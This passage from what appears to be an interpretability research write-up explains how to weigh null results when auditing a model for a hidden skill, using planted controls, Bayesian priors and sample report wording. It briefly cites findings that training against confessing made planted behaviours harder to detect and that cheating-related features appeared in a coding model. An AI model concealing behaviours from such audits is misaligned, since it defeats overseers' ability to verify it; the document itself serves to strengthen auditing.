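so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the sensitivity is above about 86 percent. Ten out of ten would support only 74 percent, and 19 out of 20 would support 78 percent. To support 95 percent, the audit would have to find 59 out of 59.

The auditor also needs a prior, p, which is the probability that the model had the skill before the search. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability that the model has the skill despite a null result is

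p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

With a prior of 30 percent and a sensitivity of 86 percent, the probability that the skill is present after a search finds nothing is 0.042 / 0.742, or about 6 percent. With a sensitivity of 20 percent, it is 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26 percent, so the search has barely changed the estimate.

| Sensitivity | Prior 10% | Prior 30% | Prior 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9% | 28% | 58% |
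| 20% | 8% | 26% | 55% |
| 43% | 6% | 20% | 46% |
| 86% | 2% | 6% | 17% |
| 95% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

The 9 percent row is plausible, since SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recovered only about 9 percent of the known features. An auditor who relied entirely on such an SAE having a latent for the skill could have a sensitivity that low.

A single overall figure for sensitivity can hide a complete failure on one kind of code. Suppose an audit finds 16 of 16 skills planted in single directions and none of 4 planted in combination codes. Its overall sensitivity is 80 percent, but it has never found a skill in a combination code. Four controls of one kind are too few, because four misses are consistent with any sensitivity to combination codes up to 53 percent. If the auditor thinks both kinds of encoding are equally likely, and the sensitivities are 86 percent for single directions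 and 20 percent for combination codes, the combined sensitivity is 53 percent. A null result then lowers the probability that the skill is present from a prior of 30 percent to 17 percent.

Several null results are weaker evidence when the tests share blind spots. Suppose the skill has a 30 percent chance of being present before testing, and each of five tests has a sensitivity of 50 percent. If the tests are independent, five null results reduce that chance to 1.3 percent. If all five miss the same half of encodings, the chance falls only to 18 percent, the same as after one test. The auditor should therefore run the complete set of tests on every control and count how often at least one succeeds, instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

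False alarms weaken a positive result much more than a null one. If an audit raises no alarms on 20 models that lack the skill, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 percent. At that rate and a sensitivity of 86 percent, the chance that a model has the skill despite a null result rises only from 6 to 6.5 percent, but a positive result would be correct only 72 percent of the time.

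### Why planted skills may be easier to find

All of these calculations use the sensitivity to planted skills, and natural skills may be harder to find. In *AuditBench*, behaviours planted with synthetic documents were easier to find than those planted with demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made behaviours harder to find. If sensitivity varies this much with the training method among planted behaviours, it could easily differ again for skills a model learned in ordinary training.

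One possible reason comes from the coding model. "Fake" and "secretly" ranked highly after the model had read documents about cheating, before it had practised any cheating. The documents describe the behaviour in words, and the J-lens detects words. A model that learns to recognise streets from photographs may never connect the visual clues with words that describe them.

Planting a behaviour also usually takes a short period of training on narrow data, so the changes may be concentrated, and comparing the model with the original can reveal them. Natural skills develop alongside thousands of others and may have several redundant routes through the network. But Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, so planted behaviours may be less artificial than they seem.

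Auditors can make the controls more realistic by mixing the planted examples into a much longer run of ordinary training and by using photographs instead of written descriptions. They can also test the audit on natural skills that the model is known to have, such as recognising bird species. If the audit finds 20 of 20 planted skills but only 8 of 20 natural ones, the lower figure is the better guide to the audit's reliability.

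Without such a test, the auditor has to discount the sensitivity measured on planted skills. If the audit is half as likely to find a natural skill as a planted one, its sensitivity falls from 86 percent to 43 percent, and the chance that the model has the skill despite a null result rises from 6 percent to 20 percent. The factor of one half is a guess, so the audit report should give the results with and without it.

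### Wording the report

"The model has no representation of neighbourhoods" claims far more than a search can establish. A better report names the parts that the auditor searched, how the audit performed on controls and what the model could do when tested. For example:

> We searched layers 10 to 40 for a neuron, direction or SAE latent that carries neighbourhood-level geolocation in Tokyo, and found none. In a blind trial, the same search found 20 of 20 skills planted in single directions and 3 of 20 planted in combination codes, with no false alarms on 20 clean models. Our result is therefore good evidence against a single direction for the skill, but weak evidence against a combination code. Natural skills may be harder to find than planted ones. We also tested the skill directly. With the best of 12 prompts, the model placed 0 of 300 unpublished photographs within 1 km, and it again placed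 0 of 300 after fine-tuning on 500 photographs from other districts. We think the model is unlikely to have this skill at a useful level. We did not test other cities or longer fine-tuning.

If the model had placed 60 of the 300 photographs within 1 km, the auditor could leave the first paragraph unchanged but would have to say in the second that the model has the skill and that the auditor does not know which parts carry it.
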